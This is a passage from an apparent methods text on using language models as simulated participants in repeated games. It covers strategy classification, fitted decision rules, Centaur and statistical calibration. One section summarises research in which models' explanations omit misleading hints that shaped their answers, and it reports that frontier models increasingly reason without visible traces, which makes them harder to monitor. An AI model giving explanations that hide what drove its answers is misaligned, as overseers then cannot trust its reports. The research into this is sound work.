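| Error in the cooperation rate over time | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| Correlation of round-to-round changes | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Distance in individual cooperation rates | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.119 |
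| Error in the response after cooperating | 0.397 | 0.255 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Error in the response after defecting | 0.237 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.181 |

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose 20% random players as an illustration because that share tracked the round-to-round changes best and kept the overall shape of the curve. On most of the other measures, a population with 50% or 60% random players came closer to people. A mixture can reach the human average because random players cooperate 50% of the time, Llama 4 cooperates 29% of the time and people are in between, so the closer match doesn't mean that half of all people choose at random.

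Coin-tossers also cooperate half the time after cooperating, which is about what people did, so the error in the response after cooperating was smallest, at 0.035, when nine out of ten players ignored their neighbours. A small error in a pooled table is therefore not enough, and the researcher should also check whether the slope is right and whether individual players follow the rule or only the mixture of players does.

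### Making strategies distinguishable

In a prisoner's dilemma where both players always cooperate, the history is consistent with many strategies. A player may cooperate unconditionally, or may play tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. These strategies differ only after someone has defected, so a researcher can use a scripted partner who defects at chosen moments (C is cooperation and D is defection):

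| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |

The first defection separates the first two strategies from each other and from grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, but you can tell those last two apart only after the second defection.

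Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used a scripted partner of this kind. They had five models, all now old, play ten-round games with two players and two options. In the prisoner's dilemma, one partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and never again, and changing the wording or the order of the options made little difference.

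Akata and colleagues call this behaviour unforgiving, which fits grim trigger. But win-stay-lose-shift would produce the same moves, because a player that has switched to defection is rewarded when its partner cooperates, and so keeps defecting. We also don't know whether people would have forgiven this partner, since the study's 195 human participants played only against GPT-4. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, so its rule depended on what it was told about the partner as well as on the history of play.

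Another of their games shows that a sequence of choices can hide what a player has understood. Two players each pick one of two options and earn nothing unless they pick the same one. If both pick the first option, one player earns 10 points and the other earns 7. The second option reverses the payoffs. People often take turns. Against a partner who alternated, GPT-4 always picked the option that paid it more, so it averaged 5 points per round instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by taking turns.

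When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were right from the fifth round on, although these choices alone suggest that it had missed the pattern. When they had it predict the partner's move before each choice, it began to alternate too. Prompting it this way also improved its coordination with human partners. Asking for predictions as well as choices can therefore show whether a simulated participant fails to predict what the others will do or fails to use its predictions when it chooses.

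### Classifying strategies from play

With data from many players, a researcher can estimate the share who use each strategy on a fixed list. The usual method allows for slips, in which a player departs from their strategy. Suppose slips occur in 5% of rounds. If someone's moves match tit-for-tat in nine rounds out of ten and grim trigger in seven, the sequence is (0.95/0.05)², or 361, times as probable under tit-for-tat. The method finds the shares and slip rate that make the full set of observed sequences most probable.

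Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, applied it to 234 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person. When the players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat no longer appeared in the estimates, and unconditional cooperation was most common, also at 40%. People cooperated in about 85% of these rounds with GPT-5.2, so there were few defections that could distinguish the strategies. They therefore say only that the play is consistent with these strategies.

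If the shift is real, it affects which human data to use, because people who know they are playing against an AI may use a different rule than they use with each other. Tit-for-tat best described GPT-5.2's choices, but GPT-5.2 took part as an AI partner, not a simulated human, so this doesn't show how it would play when asked to stand in for a person.

A program can also learn to recognize strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated games in which artificial players always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. They then trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the moves. When 5% of the moves were random errors, the best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was correct about 94% of the time. The researchers used it to classify how four language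 models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, and analyzed only the classifications made with more than 90% confidence.

Win-stay-lose-shift made up 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.1% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was "always cooperate", at 31.7%, and Mistral Large's was tit-for-tat, at 29.9%. (The paper's conclusion describes Llama as mostly defecting, which contradicts these figures.)

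The 6% error rate applies only to players who use one of the four strategies. The classifier has to choose one of the four for every player, so a player with another rule, such as grim trigger, still gets a label, possibly with high confidence. When a history matched several strategies, Huynh and colleagues counted it under each of them, so the percentages are shares of labels, not players. They also had no human games under the same conditions, and they note that even people are still learning in games of fewer than 25 rounds. The results describe how the models differ from one another, but they can't show which plays most like a person.

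### Fitting behavioural models

A list of named strategies works for the prisoner's dilemma, but in other games the researcher may not know which rules to list. A more general approach is to write each candidate rule as a formula or program that gives a probability for every possible next move. The researcher then fits the rule by choosing its free numbers, such as the 0.1 and 0.8 in rule H, to make the observed moves as probable as possible.

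The candidate rules can then be compared on new games. Each rule's score is its normalized likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the moves players actually made. Suppose the five cases in the table for H and M are equally common and the data come from population H. Rule M then scores 0.50, while rule H scores only about 0.60 even though it is exactly right, because the players' choices are partly random. Small differences in this score can therefore be important.

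Testing a decision rule, like tuning a configuration, needs separate data, which should consist of whole games. If the researcher holds back only single rounds, a flexible rule can guess them from the rest of the same game.

### Evolving programs that predict each player

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a computer search to find decision rules. The human data came from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programmed opponents. Players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a loss, and got nothing for a tie. Seven of the opponents followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last move. The other eight were programmed to detect and exploit patterns in the player's moves.

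Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every opponent. Before each move, the model received a prompt with the rules and the full game history.

The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. It started from a program that gives each move a probability of one third. Gemini 2.5 Flash received some earlier programs with their scores and proposed a change. The system fitted the new program's free parameters (at most ten) to the data and scored it on how well it predicted moves and how simple its code was. High-scoring programs became the starting point for further changes. Wang and colleagues ran a separate search for people and for each model, using half the games, and kept the other half for testing.

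They compared the results with three standard models:

- The Nash equilibrium gives each move a probability of one third.
- Experience-weighted attraction is a learning model from behavioural economics, in which moves become more attractive when they have paid off or would have done so. Wang and colleagues extended it to take the last two rounds into account.
- A recurrent neural network can learn almost any pattern in a sequence, but its workings are hard to interpret.

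The evolved programs predicted all five kinds of player better than experience-weighted attraction did. They were about as good as the neural network for people and GPT OSS, and better for the other three models. (For every method, the comparison used the best of three attempts, judged on the test games, so all the scores are slightly flattering.)

To see what the programs had in common, Wang and colleagues looked at the simplest program for each player that scored within 0.005 of the best. All of them learned the value of each move from experience, and all of them tried to forecast the opponent. The forecasts differed in how much they kept track of:

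| Player | What the program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People | How often each move occurs |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each previous move |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of previous moves |

An opponent who nearly always cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move a third of the time, so a simple count of moves can't predict the next one, but Gemini's table would show that paper follows rock.

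People may still learn from sequences. The program for people can learn to beat the cycling opponent because it also stores how well each of their own moves has worked after every combination of moves in the last round. But it updates this record only for the move the person played. The programs for all four language models also update it for the other two moves, using what those would have earned, so they learn more from each round.

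The game results are consistent with this. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. They found the fixed opponents' patterns much sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against those opponents. GPT OSS did worse as the game went on. Both people and models won less often against more complicated opponents, so a researcher who looked only at this trend might have concluded that they play alike.

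A further test fitted the program for one player to the moves of another. The program for people predicted every model's moves significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves worse than the human program did. Because the test refitted the free parameters each time, the difference lies in the structure of the rules and not just in values such as how fast the players learn. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as their own model's. These three models therefore resemble each other more than they resemble people, so finding the same result in all three would be weaker evidence about people than three independent confirmations.

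### A good prediction need not reveal the cause

Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses and do not claim that people or models actually decide this way. The search found many programs that predicted each player's choices about equally well. Choosing the simplest is reasonable, but with a limit slightly different from 0.005, the choice could have been another program.

People's apparently simpler picture of the opponent may come partly from averaging over different people. Most people played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted a single program to all of them together. If some people track pairs of moves and others just repeat what won, the best single program may describe neither group. Each model's data, by contrast, came from one model without personas. Having the same people play several games and fitting a program to each person would show how much of the difference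 comes from averaging.

The programs' task was also easy in one respect, because in each round they received the true history of the game and had to predict only the next move. A program can do this well and still drift away from human behaviour when it plays a whole game, because each of its moves becomes part of the history that it reacts to. Anyone who wants to use a fitted rule in a simulation should also test it by having it play whole games.

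When several rules predict the existing data equally well, the researcher can look for a situation where their predictions differ and test it with people. The predictions of rules H and M differ most when all the other players have cooperated or none have. If four scripted group members cooperate in every round, a player following rule H will cooperate in about 90% of the following rounds, and one following rule M in about 50%. One such group distinguishes the two rules more clearly than many more rounds in which half the players cooperate. This setup is also a small version of the intervention with permanent cooperators, so it tests the forecast the simulation is supposed to make.

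## Weighing the reasons a model gives for its choices

When several decision rules fit the same choices, researchers can ask the simulated participants why they chose as they did. The answers are easy to collect and often read as if a person had written them. But the reasons a model writes can affect its choice only if it writes them before choosing, so that they are in its context when it chooses. An explanation written afterwards may be just a plausible story about the choice.

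### Reasons as support for a trust game simulation

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the models' stated reasons to support their simulation. They had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models play the trustor with 53 personas, and asked each player to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions along with its decision. They reasoned that sending money doesn't prove trust, because a program that picks amounts at random also sends money, but that if the written reasons explain the amount, it is probably not random. One GPT-4 persona wrote that it strongly believed in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5.

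The text in these examples fits the amount, but it may not describe how the model arrived at that amount. A model that was already likely to choose $5 could write a cautious justification to match.

A second game in the same study allows a better check, because it is identical to the trust game except that the other player cannot return anything. Ruling out a return cut people's average transfer by 40%, from $6.0 to $3.6, but cut GPT-4's by only 9%, from $6.9 to $6.3. The hope of a return can therefore explain little of what GPT-4 sent, although Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. GPT-4's reasons changed more noticeably than its amounts. One persona in the trust game wrote of "putting faith in people", while one in the second game wrote about fairness and kindness.

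GPT-4's reasons fit its choices better in another pair of games. In one, players could take a fixed sum or trust a person who had a 46% chance of repaying the trust. In the other, they could take a fixed sum or a gamble with the same 46% chance of winning. Among people, 54% trusted the person and 29% took the gamble, compared with 72% and 21% for GPT-4. GPT-4's reasons also changed, from the power of trust in the first game to calculated risk in the second. But the choices already show a preference for trusting a person over gambling, and the reasons add little.

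### What an explanation can leave out

A model's stated reason may omit what influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a line saying that a professor favours one answer, and examining cases where the model adopts the hinted answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this method to open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their visible answer. It collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer, and used keywords to check whether the reasoning and the answer mentioned the hint.

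| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answer omitted the hint in 67% of cases, while the reasoning omitted it in only 12%, so a researcher should save the full reasoning wherever the provider shows it. The 12% is a rough figure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that keyword checks can mislead, because reasoning may mention a hint that had no effect on it. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps in turn, so no single sentence would reveal it.

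A model's explanation of its choice in a game can omit a major influence even when nobody has planted a hint. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated far less when its persona was written as a bulleted list instead of prose. A rationale that mentioned only long-term payoffs would leave out the bullet points, which accounted for most of the difference in cooperation.

Models do not write down all of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

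A model's explanation of one answer can still help predict its others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes-or-no questions about health, business and ethics. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The explanations cut the predictors' error rate by 11% to 37%. A 30% cut, for example, would raise accuracy from 70% to 79%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. None of the questions involved another player, so the percentages may differ in games.

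### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of simulated participants can reply that people's explanations are also unreliable. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

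Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. In several experiments, observers who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same causes that participants gave.

A model trained on human writing has learned which causes sound plausible, so it can produce "I wanted to be fair" whatever led to its choice. People can also give plausible reasons that didn't lead to their choices, which is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect self-knowledge from a model. But it also makes agreement between human and simulated reasons less informative, because matching reports might both be wrong.

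However, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain something that an outsider would not guess.

Researchers also have a better idea of when to distrust people's explanations than when to distrust a model's. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The position of a pair of stockings does not meet both conditions. Experimenters know that memories fade and that people like to look good, so they ask soon after the choice and keep the answers anonymous. Hullman and colleagues point out that such intuitions and the methods for detecting errors took years to develop, and that models require different intuitions and methods.

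That work has only begun. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness varies widely between model families, and that models' explanations acknowledge the influence of social pressure less often than the influence of hints that involve breaking rules. Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, and found that misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. A search focused on hidden prejudice would have missed this pattern. A provider can also change how a model explains its choices by retraining it, whereas next year's students will probably misreport their reasons much as this year's do.

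### Three ways to test a stated reason

A researcher can test the reason a model gives for a choice by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the choice changes. The new prompt has to leave out the earlier explanation, or the model may follow it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this test for ordinary chat conversations in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In 26 of 30 responses to one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. An investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model. When the agent replaced them with "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent, rather than Gemma, proposed this explanation, but a researcher can test a model's own explanation in the same way.

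The researcher should also change facts that are irrelevant under the stated reason. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, although the victims' sex is irrelevant under that principle.

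Looking inside the model is not yet a good alternative. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) recommends that researchers who distrust simulations compare models' internal workings with those of the human mind. But when Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

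Another test is to turn the stated strategy into a program and score its predictions. According to Hullman and colleagues, Binz and colleagues (2025), who also built Centaur, used a strategy reported by a language model to construct a new cognitive model, then measured how accurately it predicted choices. Suppose a simulated responder says that it rejects any offer under $4 out of $10. The researcher makes 25 offers at each of four amounts, in separate conversations:

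| Offer | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections out of 25 | 24 | 22 | 6 | 1 |

The stated rule predicts 76 of the 100 choices correctly, while a rule that rejects only offers under $3 predicts 89. So the responder does have a minimum, but not the one in its explanation. The researcher can also score each participant's rule on the other participants' choices. If it predicts them equally well, the explanation isn't specific to that participant. The researcher has to score the rule on human choices too to find out whether it describes people.

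The third test compares the model's reasons with written or spoken reports from people who played the same game. Both groups should answer the same question at the same point in the game, and coders should sort the answers without knowing which group gave them. A model can easily imitate the wording, so the link between reasons and choices matters more than how often each reason occurs. If people who mention fear of rejection give much less in the dictator game, simulated participants who mention it should also give much less.

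Even a sensible reason can fail this kind of check in people. In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018) told proposers that a lottery would replace half of the offers and that responders would not know which ones. Proposers then offered about 48 yen less out of 1,000. Their stated expectations about rejection did not account for the lower offers, even though expecting fewer rejections would be a natural reason to offer less.

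### Testing a refusal "about fairness"

Suppose 200 simulated responders are each offered $2 out of $10, and 120 refuse, explaining that the offer was unfair. They could mean that the proposer treated them badly, or that they dislike ending up with less than someone else. Testing which explanation fits takes two more versions of the game. In the second version, a computer sets the offer at random, which removes the bad treatment but keeps the inequality if another person still receives the other $8. In the third, nobody receives the $8, which removes the inequality.

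| Who sets the offer | Who gets the other $8 | If the objection is to bad treatment | If the objection is to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | Refuse | Refuse |
| A computer, at random | A person | Accept | Refuse |
| A computer, at random | Nobody | Accept | Accept |

The researcher should run all 200 personas in each version, not just the 120 who refused. If every persona has a 60% chance of refusing, rerunning those 120 would yield only about 72 refusals even with nothing changed, and the drop would look like a large effect of the computer.

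If 116 of the 200 refuse when the computer sets the offer and a person gets the rest, the refusal rate has fallen from 60% to 58%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the change. Bad treatment then explains few of the original refusals, if any. If only 40 refuse, it explains most of them. If about 120 refuse in all three versions, neither meaning of fairness explains the refusals, and the model may be following a fixed rule about low offers.

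The human results to compare against come from Inaba and colleagues, who asked 121 Japanese students for the smallest share of 1,000 yen they would accept. When a lottery set the offer and another student still received the rest, the average minimum was about 101 yen lower than in the ordinary game. It was 82 yen lower when the offer might have come from either a person or the lottery. Everyone played the games in the same order, which may have contributed to both differences.

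Other experiments mostly agree. In *Money talks*, people rejected 34% of proposals from humans and 18% of those from computers. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, people rejected an 8/2 split less often when a coin flip had chosen it over an even split. But in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, people accepted 53% of computer offers and 52% of human ones. The simulation therefore needs human data from the same version of the game.

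A model could also pass by recalling published results. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) studied how the cause of an unfair outcome affects people's choices, and many later papers address the same question. As with the right to refuse, the researcher can guard against recall by varying the chance that the offer comes from the computer and collecting new human data.

### How much weight stated reasons can bear

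A model's untested reason for a choice can reveal that the model misread the rules, as when GPT-3.5 described 15 as the highest possible request in the 11–20 game. It can also suggest which fact to change in the next experiment. It should not count as evidence that the model reasons as people do, however human it sounds.

A reason that passes these tests can help predict how the model will respond to the kinds of changes the researcher tried. It supports a claim about people only if their choices respond to those changes in the same way. A model that refused every low offer from a person and accepted every low offer from a computer would act consistently with its stated objection to bad treatment, but the source of the offer would affect its choices far more than it affected those of the people in these experiments. When stated reasons and choices conflict, the researcher should rely on the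 choices.

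## Correcting a mismatch with human data

When simulated participants make different choices from people, a researcher can change the model so that it behaves more like people, or keep the model and correct the estimate. Changing the model may help even in games that nobody has played yet, but this isn't guaranteed. Correcting the estimate gives a statistical guarantee only if some people play the game in question.

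### Fitting prompts to one game

Manning and Horton took the first route with GPT-4o. They wrote ten candidate prompts, most of which told the model how many steps ahead it thinks, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They ran each prompt 100 times in the basic 11–20 game and calculated which mixture of prompts best matched the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. In the best mixture, 47% of the simulated participants varied between one and three steps, 34% varied between zero and five, and 11% picked low numbers at random. Most of the rest chose 20, the safe option. Five of the ten prompts got no weight, including "You are Homo Economicus."

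The mixture reduced GPT-4o's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students by 89%, but that alone proves little. Manning and Horton give the example of people who offer between $6 and $9 in a $20 dictator game. A model told to offer a random amount in that range will match them, as well as any participants the researcher held back from the same game. The problem appears only in a different game, such as one with $5, where the instruction makes no sense. An instruction such as "You are self-interested but fair" at least applies to both games.

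They therefore tested the mixture on Arad and Rubinstein's two variants. With no further fitting, it reduced the divergence by 84% in the costless variant and 71% in the cycle variant. They also tried prompts unrelated to strategy. The best mixture from a list of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar, and the best from the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types consisted of a single type. Neither came much closer to the students than plain GPT-4o, and both did worse than it in the variants.

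In the four new games with online participants, the mixture fitted to the original students' choices reduced the divergence by 53% to 73%. In two of these games, it predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices themselves did.

### Why the test games need a defined population

Results from four games that a researcher picked by hand are weak evidence about a fifth. The model may happen to do well on those four, and no statistical method can measure how typical they are, because it isn't clear what population of games they should represent.

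Manning and Horton's larger test solves this by defining the population of games first. They varied six features of the 11–20 game: the lowest and highest number, the guaranteed payment, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it and the gap that some of those rules require. Every combination counts as a game, for a total of 883,320. Since they drew their 1,500 games at random with known probabilities, the average result in the sample estimates the average over the whole family, with an ordinary confidence interval. This holds even if the model has memorized some of the games. It might have memorized every game in a hand-picked set of famous ones, but if it has memorized 1% of the family, it will have memorized about 1% of the random sample, and the estimate for the family will still be right.

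As with personas and runs, adding games improves precision more than adding people to each game. Suppose a model's error in predicting the average choice has a standard deviation of 2 tokens between games, and people's choices within a game have a standard deviation of 5 tokens. The standard error of the average error is then 0.09 tokens with 4,500 people spread over 1,500 games, compared with 0.64 tokens with the same number of people in ten games.

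In the larger test, the fitted mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, but only 1.22 times as much as a program that chose at random, with every option equally likely. The random program therefore beat plain GPT-4o by a factor of about 1.26 (1.54/1.22). By the same calculation, it also beat the Nash equilibrium and a cognitive hierarchy model with a standard setting from earlier research. Much of the mixture's improvement over GPT-4o thus came from correcting predictions that scored worse than random choice. This scoring method penalizes concentrated predictions, even though Manning and Horton mixed 20% random choices into GPT-4o's and the equilibrium's. Still, the mixture did capture something about people, who chose the simulated participants' most common number in 24% of cases, while a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

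The mixture beat plain GPT-4o in 72% of the games, so in some it probably did worse, and the family contains no bargaining over several rounds and no groups. (Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulated participants, but they preregistered the main comparisons.)

### Centaur: training a model on human choices

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself, which alters how it responds to every prompt. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each person's session as text and trained the model to predict the person's responses, not the surrounding instructions. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's.

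They then tested Centaur on data it had not seen. The table shows their results, converted to the average probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to people's choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure (three options to learn about) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
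| New domain (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur did best in every row, and in the familiar experiments it beat the specialized models in all but one case. The last row is the weakest. Its items resembled those of the American law school admission test, which offers five answers per question. If these items also had five answers, random guessing would have scored 20%.

Only a small part of this evidence involves strategic choices. Binz and colleagues report good results on economic games, among six further tests, but say they still want to add such games to the training data. In another test, Centaur correctly predicted choices in four economic games 64% of the time when the player was a person and 35% of the time when the player was an artificial agent. Human participants had also predicted people's choices more accurately than those of artificial agents.

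### What Centaur's critics found

The figures in the table come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in the prompt. As with the programs for rock-paper-scissors, this doesn't show how Centaur plays a whole game by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur both ways in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

In one task, a player chooses 100 times between two options. One pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds these probabilities swap without warning. A player who switches options only once, soon after the swap, repeats her previous choice in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. A program that always predicts a repeat therefore looks very accurate, but it never switches options when it plays by itself.

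Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it reacted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it seemed to stick with one option to the end. Llama played more like the target, so a model can predict choices better than another and still play less like the target. Because the target was a standard learning model and not a group of people, this test doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human players.

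The second task did use human data, from 31 people, and is in Centaur's training set. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task (an average of 54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Centaur could earn about as much as people while choosing differently, but the two research groups do disagree about exploration, which they measured differently. In a third task, a card-sorting test outside the training set, a specialized model beat Centaur at both prediction and play.

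Other critics found abilities that people don't have. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) mentions that it recalled more digits than people do and responded at superhuman speed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. This would be a serious fault in a simulated participant, because a new game is presented through new instructions. But they tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with the context intact, as an outside expert points out in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*.

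An imperfect simulator may still be good enough to choose between theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for rules describing how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each. In each of 25 cycles, language models designed experiments, Centaur took part in place of people, and the system rewrote whichever of two competing theories fit worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one's predictions of how often people chose a product were typically off by 14 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the better of the two textbook rules the search started from. Theories that the same system found with human participants were off by 13 points, but the system had used these ten experiments to find them.

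For this purpose, Centaur's simulated choices only had to support the right theory, which is easier than predicting every choice correctly. The task also avoided Centaur's known weakness, because each choice was independent of the last and nobody received feedback. Jagadish and colleagues advise switching to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data. Most repeated games would meet the second condition from the start.

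### When simulated choices can replace human ones

Suppose a fitted prompt or a fine-tuned model has matched people in every test so far. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) worked out when a researcher may substitute its choices for human ones and analyse them as usual. According to Hullman and colleagues' summary of the result, two conditions must hold.

One condition for generalizing beyond the tested scenarios is that the model's training data doesn't include any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalize. If there is such leakage, the model's accuracy in the tested scenarios may overstate its accuracy in the others. Tests for memorization can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, so the researcher needs a model with public training data or scenarios that are newer than the model. This condition isn't necessary if the researcher only wants to measure the model's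 accuracy and randomly samples the tested scenarios from a defined family.

The other condition is that the model's errors must leave the target estimate unchanged. For an average, the errors have to cancel out. For a difference between two groups, they have to be the same on average in both, unlike the errors in the earlier example of ultimatum and dictator offers. A regression with one variable shows how large the bias is. Take a public goods game with 20 tokens in which half the players get a low return on contributions (Z = 0) and half a high one (Z = 1). The researcher fits

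contribution = b₀ + b₁Z + noise

People contribute 8 tokens on average at the low return and 9 at the high one, so b₁ is 1. The model predicts 7.5 and 9.5. It is off by only half a token in each group, but the simulated b₁ is 2, twice the true effect. In general,

simulated b₁ = b₁ + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

Here the covariance and the variance are both 0.25, which adds 1 to the estimate. Adding more simulated participants makes matters worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting regression estimate was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

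A researcher can check the second condition only with human data from the same experiment, and a researcher with enough of that data to be sure the condition holds no longer needs the simulation.

### Statistical calibration step by step

Statistical calibration uses a smaller human sample to measure the errors instead of assuming they are harmless. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, among students at a large university.

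1. The researcher draws 200 students at random and has them play. They give 9.0 tokens on average.
2. The model predicts what each of these 200 students will give, using information such as age and subject of study but not their choices. Its predictions average 11.0.
3. The model makes the same kind of prediction for 10,000 more students from the same university, who never play. These average 11.2.
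4. For the 200 students, the model was 2.0 tokens too high. The researcher applies this correction to the large group:

11.2 + (9.0 − 11.0) = 9.2

This correction works even if the model is badly wrong, as long as its average error is the same for both groups. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance differences. The model's training data must also exclude the choices of the 200, or its error for them would be misleadingly small.

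The result is 9.2 instead of 9.0 because the model expects 0.2 tokens more from the 10,000 than from the 200. This suggests that the researcher happened to draw slightly ungenerous students. How seriously to take the hint depends on how well the model predicts, so a more flexible version gives it a weight w:

estimate = 9.0 + w × (11.2 − 11.0)

With w = 1 this is the calculation above, and with w = 0 it uses only the human data. When there are many more predictions than people, the best weight is about the slope from regressing the 200 students' actual contributions on their predicted ones. If students give 0.4 tokens more for every extra token the model predicts, w is 0.4 and the estimate is 9.08. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In large samples, the best weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human data alone. A fixed weight of 1 can make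 it less precise. If the predictions vary as much as real contributions but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them, using w = 1 with 200 students is only as precise as using human data alone from 143.

To estimate an effect, the researcher should correct each condition separately. In the regression example, a human sample would show that the model is 0.5 tokens too low at the low return and 0.5 too high at the high return. The corrected averages are 8 and 9, which give the correct effect of 1. A single correction for both conditions would be zero, because the two errors cancel, and would leave the effect at 2. Ludwig and colleagues' method goes further and estimates how the error depends on the characteristics of the person and the scenario, then subtracts the expected error from each prediction.

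### How much precision the predictions add

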